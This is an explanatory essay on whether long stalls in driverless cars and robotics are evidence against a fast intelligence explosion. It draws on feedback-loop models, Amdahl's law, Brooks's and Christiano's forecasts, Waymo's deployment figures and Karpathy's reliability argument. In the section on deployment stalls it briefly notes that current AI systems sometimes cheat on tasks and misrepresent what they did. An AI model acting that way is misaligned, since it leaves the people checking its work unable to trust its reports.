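# How stalled domains such as driving and robotics figure in arguments about an intelligence explosion

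## What an intelligence explosion is and where stalled domains enter the argument

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to improve their successors, the successors do the research better, and each further improvement comes sooner than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would end up far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

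In Good's version, each machine designs the next, but somebody still has to build it. In AI, that can take a few months of computation on chips a company already owns, or it can require a new factory. Much of the disagreement over driving and robotics is about which of these is needed.

People also differ on how much acceleration counts as an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by more than twenty researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, uses the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition includes a single large jump in speed as well as runaway acceleration.

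### Three loops and the physical work in each

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. The loops involve very different amounts of physical work.

In the software loop, AI finds better training algorithms, produces better training data and gets more out of existing models. In the central case, AI does all of an AI company's research and engineering. This loop requires almost no physical work because the chips are already running. The main delay is training a new frontier model, which takes about three months, while improving a finished model takes much less time. If this loop alone causes runaway progress with a roughly fixed stock of chips, the result is a software-only explosion.

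In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research and design at firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Better chips then run more or better AI. Davidson and colleagues class this loop as virtual too, because it covers only the thinking. Hardware experiments are still physical, and factories need many months to fit the new technology into their lines and make enough chips to matter. People and existing machines can do this physical work without a new kind of robot.

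Every step of the chip-production loop is physical. AI and robots mine the raw materials, transport them, and build and run the factories, and the extra chips support more AI. A chip factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues expect this loop to close last, partly because AI has progressed relatively slowly in robotics.

A long stall in robotics would therefore hold up the chip-production loop almost completely but leave the software loop unaffected. How much that matters depends on how far software alone can drive acceleration. In one of the scenarios the three authors find plausible, the software and chip-technology loops are too weak to do so, and the explosion depends on the chip-production loop. It then starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and only later becomes extremely fast.

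In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of one trip around the loop the generation time. He shows that growth cannot head for infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If the loop includes construction work, its generation time would have to shrink a lot to meet that condition.

### Stalls, Moravec's paradox and time horizons

A stall here means a capability stall, a period of years in which AI stays below skilled human performance in a domain even though people are working hard on it. One long stall was in finding objects in photographs. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but Erdil notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that software didn't match people at marking out each cat in a picture until the 2010s.

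In a deployment stall, the system can do the task, but cost, law or trust keeps it out of use. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes driverless cars in roughly these terms in a January 2026 essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. He judges that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers, yet some people are pushing to ban them. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. Only part of that time went into teaching the cars to drive, so the total overstates the length of the capability stall.

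The distinction matters because the two kinds of stall are evidence about different things. A city's ban on driverless taxis is not evidence about how soon AI can do AI research. An AI company can use a new model in its own research almost at once, and has a strong competitive reason to. Trust is still an issue inside a laboratory, and somebody has to check the work, because current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they did, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. But the obstacles that keep a capable car off the road mostly limit AI's effects on the economy.

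Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are often harder for machines than tasks that people find intellectually difficult, also applies to driving and robotics. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed the difference to evolution, because natural selection has shaped seeing and moving for a billion years and abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000 years.

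Erdil's explanation is that natural selection must have improved the way brains learn, because the human genome holds far too little information to specify the brain's connections. Selection had the most time and pressure to do this for skills that are both old and vital to survival, so the brain's methods for those skills are hard to beat. On newer skills, AI can make up for worse algorithms with far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Erdil concludes that AI will automate software engineering and the abstract parts of scientific research, including AI research, before it automates the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. If so, a stall in robotics is weak evidence about whether AI can automate AI research, because robotics relies more on the old skills that are hard for AI.

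Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology, rejects Moravec's paradox as a guide to anything. He says nobody has tested it, and that a fair test would require sampling from all tasks and rating how hard each one is for people and for machines. He argues that the pattern appears because AI researchers mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs. He adds that reasoning turned out to be easy for machines only in closed domains like chess, and that open-ended reasoning in law or science remains unsolved.

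The sampling objection seems right, but it does not refute Erdil's mechanism, which is a separate hypothesis and part of a picture he calls speculative. On software, the order of progress has so far matched his prediction. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. But this is only one successful prediction, and it concerns code, where a machine can often check the answer. Narayanan doubts that the less checkable parts of research are equally easy for AI.

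Comparing domains requires a shared scale. The most common is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses for software and research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with 50% probability. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes. Because it fails on the other half, a model can have a long horizon and still be far too unreliable for a task like driving.

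### The skeptic's inference

With those terms in hand, the argument from stalled domains goes like this:

1. In driving and robotics, impressive demonstrations came many years before dependable competence.
2. AI research, or else the effects that an explosion is supposed to have on the world, takes competence of a similar kind.
3. The same long gap will therefore appear there, and nothing will close it abruptly.
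4. So an intelligence explosion will be slow, or will not happen.

Premise 2 contains an "or", and its two halves support different conclusions. One half is about effects. Liang points out in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still takes, that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and regulatory approval take time that no amount of thinking removes. Chan and colleagues similarly grant that even AI that is superhuman in every domain might not greatly speed up technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. But slow effects don't by themselves imply a slow explosion, since AI could become vastly more capable inside data centres while hospitals and building sites change at their old pace. Showing that the explosion will be slow requires a further argument about research.

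Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, responds to *AI 2027* in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI multiplies the speed of AI research, eventually a hundredfold, within a few years. Lambert argues that AI research lacks the clear feedback available to AlphaGo, the program that far surpassed human players at Go, which trained in an environment containing only the game and an unambiguous score. Much of AI research consists of exploring data, building intuitions and betting on a large training run because of a feeling. In his own work on the Tülu 3 models, for example, a small synthetic dataset for instruction-following also improved mathematics and reasoning, which he considers a lucky find rather than the result of optimising for those gains. When AI companies extend reinforcement learning (training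 by trial and reward) to new kinds of domain, he expects progress to look like robotics, which he calls "a slow grind".

The comparison is only partly fair. Two of the difficulties Lambert lists for real-world control are that different systems take different kinds of action, and that the physical world drifts, so some retraining only maintains existing performance. Neither is much of a problem for an AI that edits code and launches experiments on a computing cluster. The shortage of clean feedback does apply to such an AI, but Lambert argues for this by example and does not measure how much the shortage slows research.

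A commenter on the post, who thinks a software-only explosion is likely, replies that *AI 2027* already accounts for the messy part of research. In that scenario, AI that fully automates research engineering speeds up progress about fivefold (the commenter would say threefold). Getting from there to AI that beats the best researchers at the whole job would take people about five years without AI help. Larger speedups come only after AI can do the messy part too. Both sides therefore accept that this gap exists but disagree about its length.

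There are two general replies to the inference, and neither disputes premise 1.

People who say that the loop can run in software first reject premise 2, at least for research. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies hold unmatched data on their own workflows. On this view, robots' difficulty with laundry is irrelevant. But even a purely digital loop has to overcome diminishing returns. Economists summarise these with the returns to software research (r), the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is too low, the software loop fades and the explosion has to go through chip factories, where premise 2 is plainly true.

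The other reply rejects premise 3 on the grounds that stalls end abruptly. The standard example is computer vision, which AI as Normal Technology discusses briefly. People used to cite vision as proof that perception was hard for machines, but around 2012 and 2013 deep learning sharply improved object recognition. Researchers had most of the scientific ideas in the 1980s but lacked graphics chips and the insight to use them. This is a counterexample to the assumption that slow domains stay slow. But the breakthrough came only after decades, when an outside ingredient became available, so it is much better evidence that robotics could advance suddenly in any given year than that it will do so on schedule. Narayanan uses the example to warn against false comfort about robots, though he still expects any breakthrough to take a long time to spread through the economy.

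### How much a slow step holds back the whole

Underneath premise 2 lies a piece of arithmetic that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Let p be the share of the work, measured in time, that AI speeds up, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds it up. The whole then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project lasts 100 days and AI can speed up 90 of them, so that p = 0.9. If AI does its share ten times faster, those 90 days become 9, the other 10 stay the same, and the project takes 19 days, a speedup of about 5.3. If AI does its share a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, a speedup of about 9.2, and the 10 days that AI can't speed up make up more than nine-tenths of that time. With unlimited s, only those 10 days remain, so the speedup can't exceed tenfold. The ceiling would be a hundredfold at p = 0.99 and twofold at p = 0.5.

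This is the skeptic's strongest argument, because it requires AI to be bad at only a small remainder of the work. But it doesn't refute an intelligence explosion. A tenfold speedup fits five years of progress into six months, which already meets Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, even without runaway growth.

Liang applies the same formula to the work left to a person, where the slow share is the fraction of decisions so novel that an AI agent cannot guess what the person wants. In his simulations, with tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions, human effort grew in proportion to the size of the task for every type of agent. When 30% of decisions were novel, a more capable agent that corrected most of its own mistakes cut the effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but doubling the size of the task still about doubled the effort. Liang says the simulations illustrate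 his assumptions but do not prove them. He thinks the assumption most likely to fail is that the agent learns nothing during the task.

The ceiling rises a great deal if researchers can skip some of the slow work, which they sometimes can. If they find a way to skip half of the 10 slow days, the ceiling on the speedup of the original 100-day project goes from tenfold to twentyfold, and if they can skip them all, there is no ceiling. For example, a company might keep improving one model after training to avoid another three-month training run. Chan and colleagues mention this workaround but admit that nobody knows how far it can be taken. The software-first reply applies the same idea on a large scale by choosing the path to better AI that leaves out the physical steps.

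Researchers can also substitute plentiful fast work for scarce slow work. A thousand quick experiments might partly replace one person's good judgement about which experiment to run. Tadepalli's model of AI research includes this effect through the elasticity of substitution, σ, which lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. With unlimited AI labour, the ceiling on the speedup is 1/(1 − p) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ), where p is now the share of research tasks that AI can perform. If σ is close to 0, tasks must be done in nearly fixed proportions, and p = 0.9 gives the familiar tenfold ceiling. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses in his calibration, the ceiling for the same p is roughly 370-fold.

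The slow share can also shrink as AI improves. In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates every research task, but an explosion can still happen if the human-only share falls fast enough and AI labour also becomes cheaper fast enough. He uses the trend in time horizons to estimate how fast the human-only share falls. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible result for a wider economic model, in which bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. Tadepalli's model covers only AI labour replacing human labour. It leaves out the computing power that experiments and training runs use, which could also limit an explosion.

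So the formula is only as reliable as its inputs, and for AI research the important ones are missing. Chan and colleagues say the field lacks data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate and how strongly those tasks would hold back the rest. Driving and robotics enter the argument largely as substitutes for that data.

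## Driverless cars as a test of general intelligence: Brooks's argument and Christiano's bets

The simplest way to use driving to forecast progress in AI generally is to assume that any general intelligence could drive. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level capabilities, should be able to drive at least as well as a person, so it can't arrive before AI can drive. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project until about the time it became Waymo, had recently said that driverless cars would join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". Counting from 2019, that would put AGI in 2049 at the earliest. Brooks expected it to take far longer because he considers driving a very low bound, and in his talks at the time he gave 2300 as the year AGI would arrive.

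Several readers objected that cities could make driving easier for machines, for example by putting beacons in the road. Brooks agreed that they probably would, but said this was beside the point because he was comparing AGI with driving on roads as they are.

### Which date to use for driving

If AGI includes the ability to drive, then AGI cannot arrive before the first AI that can drive. This inference is sound, but it is hard to choose a date for the first AI that can drive.

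Urmson's figure is a poor choice. One of Brooks's readers collected other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. The phase-in sounds like the time it takes to replace the cars on the road, which is a matter of deployment. Brooks disagreed, saying that Urmson meant Level 5, the industry's term for a car that can drive on any road at any time without human help, whereas the early services would work only in limited areas. Driving without human help in a set area and suitable conditions is called Level 4. The reader seems to be right about Urmson, since none of the quoted interviews mentions Level 5. But Brooks's argument doesn't really depend on Urmson, because nobody yet claims to have reached Level 5, as Brooks (2026) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

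If AGI requires only Level 4 driving, driverless taxis have nearly met the bound, so it no longer pushes back the earliest date for AGI by much. If AGI requires Level 5, the bound still holds, but nobody knows when Level 5 will arrive.

Taking the date from people who work on cars raises another problem. Anyone who expects AGI in 2035 also expects AI to be able to drive by then, because AGI could do it. A forecast that extrapolates from progress on cars leaves out this possibility. So the inequality can't settle the dispute by itself. Brooks also has to judge the driving expert a more reliable forecaster than the people whose AGI forecasts conflict with the expert's, which was a reasonable judgement in 2019.

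A software-only explosion requires only AI that can do AI research, which is much less than AGI. General intelligence includes both research and driving, but machines could master either first. It also includes chess, which computers mastered long before they could drive. To apply his bound to research, Brooks would also have to assume that driving is easier for a machine than research is. Erdil's explanation of Moravec's paradox predicts the reverse, even though most adults can drive and very few can do AI research.

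The bound applies to the chip-production loop, because an AI that can't drive a truck across a building site can't run that loop without people. Brooks's argument is therefore a reason to expect a late industrial explosion, but only a weak reason to expect slow progress inside an AI company.

### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a set of dated predictions, which he promised to score every year until 2050. For driverless taxis he mostly gave the earliest year in which he thought something could happen:

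| Prediction for the United States | No earlier than |
|---|---|
| A service with fixed stops in one major city, with limits on weather and time of day | 2021 |
| Such services in 10 major cities, with people driving the same cars at other times | 2025 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 |
| A service in one major city with pick-up and drop-off anywhere within its area | 2032 |

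Brooks's forecasts were much more accurate than those of the executives he was arguing with. His January 2026 scorecard lists twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true.

His 2032 prediction is more awkward for him, because by the start of 2025 he had written that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he expected no earlier than 2032. He doesn't count it as the service he predicted, partly because the cars don't always stop where the rider wants, but mainly because people help them remotely. He has added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that resemble what he predicted but fall short of what companies had promised.

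Brooks has good examples of driverless cars relying on people. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Outside his house, Brooks had to walk towards a Waymo three times to keep it from squeezing past a delivery truck whose load stuck out at the back.

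In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 update, Brooks (2026) relaxes his rule and now accepts services with remote helpers for the 50-city prediction. He declares 18 months early that he got it right. He expected Waymo to go from five cities to ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. Waymo has since reached 15, but more than tripling in a year still looks very unlikely.

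The same table still lists the 2032 prediction as open. If Brooks relaxed the rule there too, Waymo would come close to refuting the prediction, and its imprecise stops would be the only remaining objection. So he has been roughly right about how fast the service would spread, but probably too pessimistic about when the cars could do most of the driving.

### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bet at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets because everyone disagreed with him. He initially put the probability at 60%, then lowered it to 50–60% by mid-2017 and to less than 50% by 2018, and he ultimately lost the bets. Christiano (2023) writes on the forum LessWrong that the first service that might have counted was Waymo's in Phoenix in 2022, and that it was still the only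 clear case by the deadline.

In hindsight, Christiano would have said 30–40%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and nearly everyone he talked to thought 50% was too high, including three people who worked on self-driving cars and thought it was crazy. But he considers 10% about as unreasonable as 60%, because faster technical progress could have changed the result, and the pandemic was a major setback for ride-hailing.

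A dozen lost bets on the same event amount to one piece of evidence. Suppose that in 2016 you trusted two forecasters equally, an optimist who gave the event a 60% chance of happening and a skeptic who gave it 10%. They therefore gave failure a 40% and a 90% chance. After the failure, your trust in the skeptic should rise from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%. Christiano likewise concludes that he should put somewhat more trust in skeptical priors, though he says this "hasn't been a huge effect" on his views. He reports that about as many of his AI predictions over those seven years missed in the other direction.

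Christiano draws a stronger lesson about the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", which he says is much bigger than academic benchmarks suggest and which he expects throughout machine learning. According to a commenter on his post, the gap arises because engineers solve the problem that everyone regards as the main obstacle, then find many smaller problems that they also have to solve before anyone can use the result. The lesson applies to AI research too, since an agent that scores well on short, tidy research tasks may still be far from running a project. Christiano thinks people should stay very uncertain about how long the gap lasts.

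Christiano declines to conclude that reliability will hold back software as much as it held back driving. Most driving is easy, and the main task is to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous moments. A driver has to make a long series of snap decisions without checking them, whereas a software engineer can write tests, reread the code and try again. Christiano also cites Moravec's paradox as a reason to doubt that driving was ever easier to automate than software engineering.

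That seems right for much of AI research, where a failed experiment usually wastes some computing time and harms nobody. It is less convincing for a large training run, which can take months, or for a bug that corrupts a result without causing any test to fail. Christiano's comparison shows that research tolerates more errors than driving does, but he doesn't try to measure how many more.

Another commenter argues that the hardware also differs. Developers can improve a language model in a data centre by making it bigger, but a car has to carry its computer. By the commenter's rough calculation, Tesla's chip draws 36 watts, which over ten hours uses 0.36 of the battery's roughly 55 kilowatt-hours and reduces the car's range by about 0.7%. Ten times the computing would reduce the range by about 6.5%, and a hundred times by about 65%. If that is even approximately correct, driving has stalled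 partly because of a limit that an AI researcher in a data centre doesn't face.

Christiano also used the bets to think about his own AI forecast, a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He thinks he should have given driverless cars about the same odds in 2016. People working on cars thought 30% was too high for cars, while the AGI researchers he most respects thought it was too low for AI. This difference is a fair reason not to apply the lesson about trusting skeptics directly to AI, but a limited one, because he chose the AGI researchers himself.

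### Has Waymo now met the terms?

When a reader asked whether he would take the same even-odds bet for July 2028, Christiano said yes. His median estimate was that a member of the public would be able to hail a driverless car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities in 2.5 years, or by about January 2026. Some of the original bets also required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes, and his median for that version was 3.5 years, or about January 2027. He had changed both numbers within a minute of posting them, and told readers to take that as a sign of how stable they were.

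Waymo ended 2025 in five cities. By March 2026, Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026) listed ten: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta, Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Orlando is not among the 50 largest cities, but Nashville, Denver and San Diego are, and all three had a service by early September, when Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) put the total at 14. So if a launched service is enough, Waymo met the terms at most about eight months after Christiano's median date.

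It's less clear that any member of the public could hail a car in all those places. In Dallas, Waymo served people from an interest list for about six months before opening to everyone on 4 August 2026 (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). In Denver, San Diego and Tampa, it began by gradually giving access to people who had signed up. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers book through Uber and can ask for a Waymo but may not get one. The published totals include both open and restricted cities, so they don't show when the tenth large city fully opened. Waymo has until July 2028 to remove the remaining restrictions, and Christiano's side of the repeated bet looks very likely to win.

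Ten cities will almost certainly not meet the stricter commuting version of the test by January 2027. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates of each Waymo service area in September. Waymo covered more than 900 square kilometres around Phoenix but only about 130 in Houston, a city of more than 1,600. Commutes cluster in the centre, so the service area probably covers a larger share of Houston's commutes than of its land, but that share is unlikely to exceed half. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo began adding about 650 square kilometres across five areas in late October, but Houston was not among them.

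The latest counts are both 15 cities or markets, from Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) in October and its *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) in December.

| Date | Cities or markets | Paid rides a week | Vehicles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | A few | About 50,000 | – | Infobae |
| August 2025 | 5 | – | About 1,800 | Brooks |
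| February 2026 | 6 | Over 400,000 | – | Infobae |
| March 2026 | 10 | 500,000 | About 3,000 | Liberal.gr |
| September 2026 | 14 | – | Over 3,600 | Compton; Herger |
| December 2026 | 15 | Over 500,000 (reported earlier in the year) | – | Infobae |

Urmson had expected tens of thousands of driverless vehicles by 2024, so even the forecaster Brooks relied on for a late date was too optimistic about early deployment.

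Tesla may add to these totals. Brooks said in his mid-2026 update that all its taxis still had a person inside or in a car following behind. But Tesla began offering driverless rides in San Antonio on 9 November, according to TPR's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), and it had more than 1,500 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas that month, up from 42 in May. Some of the registered vehicles may not be carrying passengers.

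### How much people still help

Waymo's remote workers, some of whom are in the Philippines, advise the cars but don't teleoperate them. The company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that the workers "provide guidance" and that the car always does the driving, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026).

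Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports figures from California's regulator showing 161,824 remote-assistance stops over 33.3 million miles between July and September. That is one stop per 206 miles, or about one per 25 rides. Brooks wrote in his January scorecard that people believed help came every few miles. The two figures may not be comparable, because a count of stops could miss requests a car sends while moving. But if the regulator's count is roughly complete, the cars do nearly all of the driving, which weakens Brooks's reason for not counting the service.

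The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. Two quarters are too few to show a plateau, but if the rate stays there, the number of helpers has to grow in proportion to the miles driven. That includes miles with no rider aboard, which made up 47.9% of the total in the third quarter.

### What kind of ending this is

Nothing in this record looks like an abrupt end to the stall. Waymo's weekly rides nationwide grew tenfold in the 22 months to March 2026, doubling about every six and a half months. At that pace they would have reached nearly 1.3 million by December, but no national figure that high has appeared. In California, where the numbers are more recent, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier. That growth is fast, but much slower than the earlier national rate. California rides in the third quarter were also 3%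 lower than in the second.

The pace now depends largely on deployment. Waymo started in San Diego only after receiving final approval in August, which Aere (2026) reported in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*. In Texas, by contrast, permissive rules helped attract both companies. Money also affects the pace. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, calculates that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $5.50 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. That division also contains other businesses, however.

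Some of the delay still comes from the cars' limited capability. In May 2026 Waymo recalled vehicles after floodwater washed one off a road in San Antonio, and that month it also took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents. The cars began returning to freeways only at the end of July. Waymo carries passengers no further north than Denver, and most of the cities it serves rarely get much snow.

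Driverless cars are best described as having stalled first on capability and then on deployment. The deployment stall is easing while engineers resolve what remains of the capability stall. More than a decade of road testing came before the Phoenix service of 2022, and expanding to ten cities took about four more years. The first period is the relevant one for forecasting AI research, because it shows how long a machine can remain pretty good without being good enough. Most of the next four years were spent on permits, vehicles, funding and local conditions, nearly all of which an AI company can skip when it uses a new model in its own research.

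## Karpathy's argument from reliability in driving to reliability in software

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, thinks serious software tolerates about as few errors as driving does, whereas Christiano thinks software tolerates more. Karpathy made his case in October 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why self-driving had taken ten years (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*).

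Karpathy replied that work on self-driving started long before that and is still far from finished. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, Karpathy had a perfect ride around Palo Alto through a friend at what is now Waymo, and concluded that the product was very close.

He explains the long wait since then as a "march of nines". Each nine of reliability is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so a demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. Karpathy says every nine takes about the same amount of work. In his five years or so at Tesla, the team added two or three nines (he wasn't sure which), and more remain.

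The number of nines depends on the unit, such as a mile or a trip. Patel mentions that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, which is between five and six nines per mile but between four and five per ten-mile trip. Karpathy doesn't say which unit he means, so nobody can check his count against Tesla's record. His claim that each nine takes the same amount of work comes from his experience, not from a measurement.

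Karpathy applies the same argument to software. A mistake in production code can open a security hole and leak millions of people's Social Security numbers, and he thinks bad software can do almost unlimited damage. He makes an exception for "vibe coding", his term for letting a model write a program without reading the code closely. For other software, he expects the same long gap between demonstration and product as in driving.

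### Patel's objections

People often say that driving took so long because mistakes on the road do so much harm. Patel observed that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it also had to go seven years without a mistake, roughly as long as a human driver does. He added that an agent writes code constantly, so it would produce seven years' worth of work much sooner. Karpathy agreed that breaking an important system is very easy, and said that software may be the harder problem because it covers so many more situations than driving. This is a good argument about code that millions of people depend on, but most research code never reaches them.

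Patel next objected that much of the decade went into robust perception and common sense, such as understanding a person waving traffic down the road. Large models now have a good deal of both, so moving them into a new kind of work might resemble taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this the models already have, because they still make many mistakes and have many gaps. But he also said that a special-purpose system may be harder to build because it isn't derived from something more general. That helps Patel's case, because it suggests driving was slow partly for a reason that no longer applies.

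Karpathy conceded most of the other differences Patel raised between driving and software. Patel pointed out that a car has to react at once, which limits the size of its model. Karpathy thought this was roughly right, though he expects that serving knowledge work to huge numbers of people will involve some speed requirements too. Patel also said that every additional driverless taxi requires another car, while another session with a language model costs little once the model is trained. Karpathy answered that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world" and that he expected industry to adopt software much faster. He still expects trouble with law, insurance and public opinion, including some equivalent of the people who put traffic cones on Waymo's cars.

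These concessions mainly imply a shorter deployment stall. Cheap copying lets a company deploy a reliable agent quickly, but it doesn't improve the agent's reliability. The concessions therefore don't refute the argument about nines, and how much that argument matters depends on how many nines AI agents have and how many they need.

### What a long time horizon is worth at 99%

Time horizons offer a rough way to count. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of a task, however long the task is. If its 50% horizon is T, its chance of completing a task of length t is then (1/2) raised to the power t/T. The longest task it can complete with probability p is

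T × ln(1/p) / ln 2

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length if the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 83 seconds |

*When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, cites METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" sixteen hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Assuming a constant failure rate, a model that succeeds half the time on sixteen-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about fifteen minutes.

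Even the quarter of an hour is probably too high. METR puts the same model's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, compared with 5 hours 9 minutes in the table, and the true gap may be larger because 16 hours is a minimum. The model evidently fails on short tasks more often than a constant rate implies, perhaps because it can't do certain kinds of task even when they are short. A logistic curve drawn through METR's 50% and 80% horizons, with task length on a logarithmic scale, gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. That is a long extrapolation from two points, but a direct measurement at 99% would also be unreliable if just one task in every hundred were faulty.

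The same arithmetic also offers some encouragement to people who expect fast progress. If failures come at a constant rate, making the horizon ten times longer cuts failures on any short task about tenfold, which adds one nine of reliability. That takes 3.3 doublings. Favaro and Clark say horizons now double about every four months, compared with about every seven months earlier, so a nine would take 13 months at the recent pace and 23 at the older one. Karpathy's figure of two or three nines in five years works out to one every 20 to 30 months.

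So equal work for every nine is compatible with exponential progress, because each nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. To complete 16-hour tasks 99% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 1,100 hours, which is six doublings away, or roughly two years at the recent pace. I wouldn't rely on that date, given how badly the constant-rate assumption did at 80%, but it is well short of a decade.

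### How reliable an AI researcher has to be

Karpathy built one of the clearest examples of research that needs very few nines of reliability. In March 2026 he released autoresearch, a small project in which an AI agent improves the code that trains a language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improved or discards it if not, and starts again (Karpathy, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that in one two-day run the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Garry's List reports that in another run, on a larger setup, the agent kept 29 of 276 changes.

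The two-day run was useful even though about 97% of its experiments led to nothing. Most of these weren't errors in the way a crash is, since most ideas that human researchers try don't work either. But the loop discards both bad ideas and botched edits. The method also works outside AI research. Willison (2026) describes how Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant of it to make the company's template software parse and render pages 53% faster.

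Retrying can make up for much of an agent's unreliability. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 99.2% chance of at least one success in seven attempts. With a perfect way to identify a successful attempt, Mythos Preview could therefore complete 16-hour tasks with 99% reliability, at seven times the cost. This assumes that the attempts fail independently. If the agent misunderstands the task, it may fail all seven times for the same reason.

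The check must also be reliable. Suppose 20 of 700 changes are real improvements and the test wrongly passes 5% of the other 680. The agent then keeps 34 useless changes along with the 20 good ones. If a second, independent test is equally strict, fewer than 2 of the 34 survive. In *Auto-research*, a newsletter article on the project, adlrocha notes that some of the gains from one session didn't reappear in the next, and quotes Karpathy as saying "These things are fragile". Running hundreds of experiments against a single measure makes the problem worse, because with enough tries some changes will score well by luck.

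Autoresearch works on a model that takes about two hours to train, but a frontier training run occupies a large share of a company's chips, so nobody can make seven attempts at it and keep the best. Researchers can test their changes on small models first, as Karpathy did, but some problems appear only at full size. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists the engineering needed to scale toy models up to production among the specialist jobs that AI would have to automate, and says AI can help more with some of these jobs than with others.

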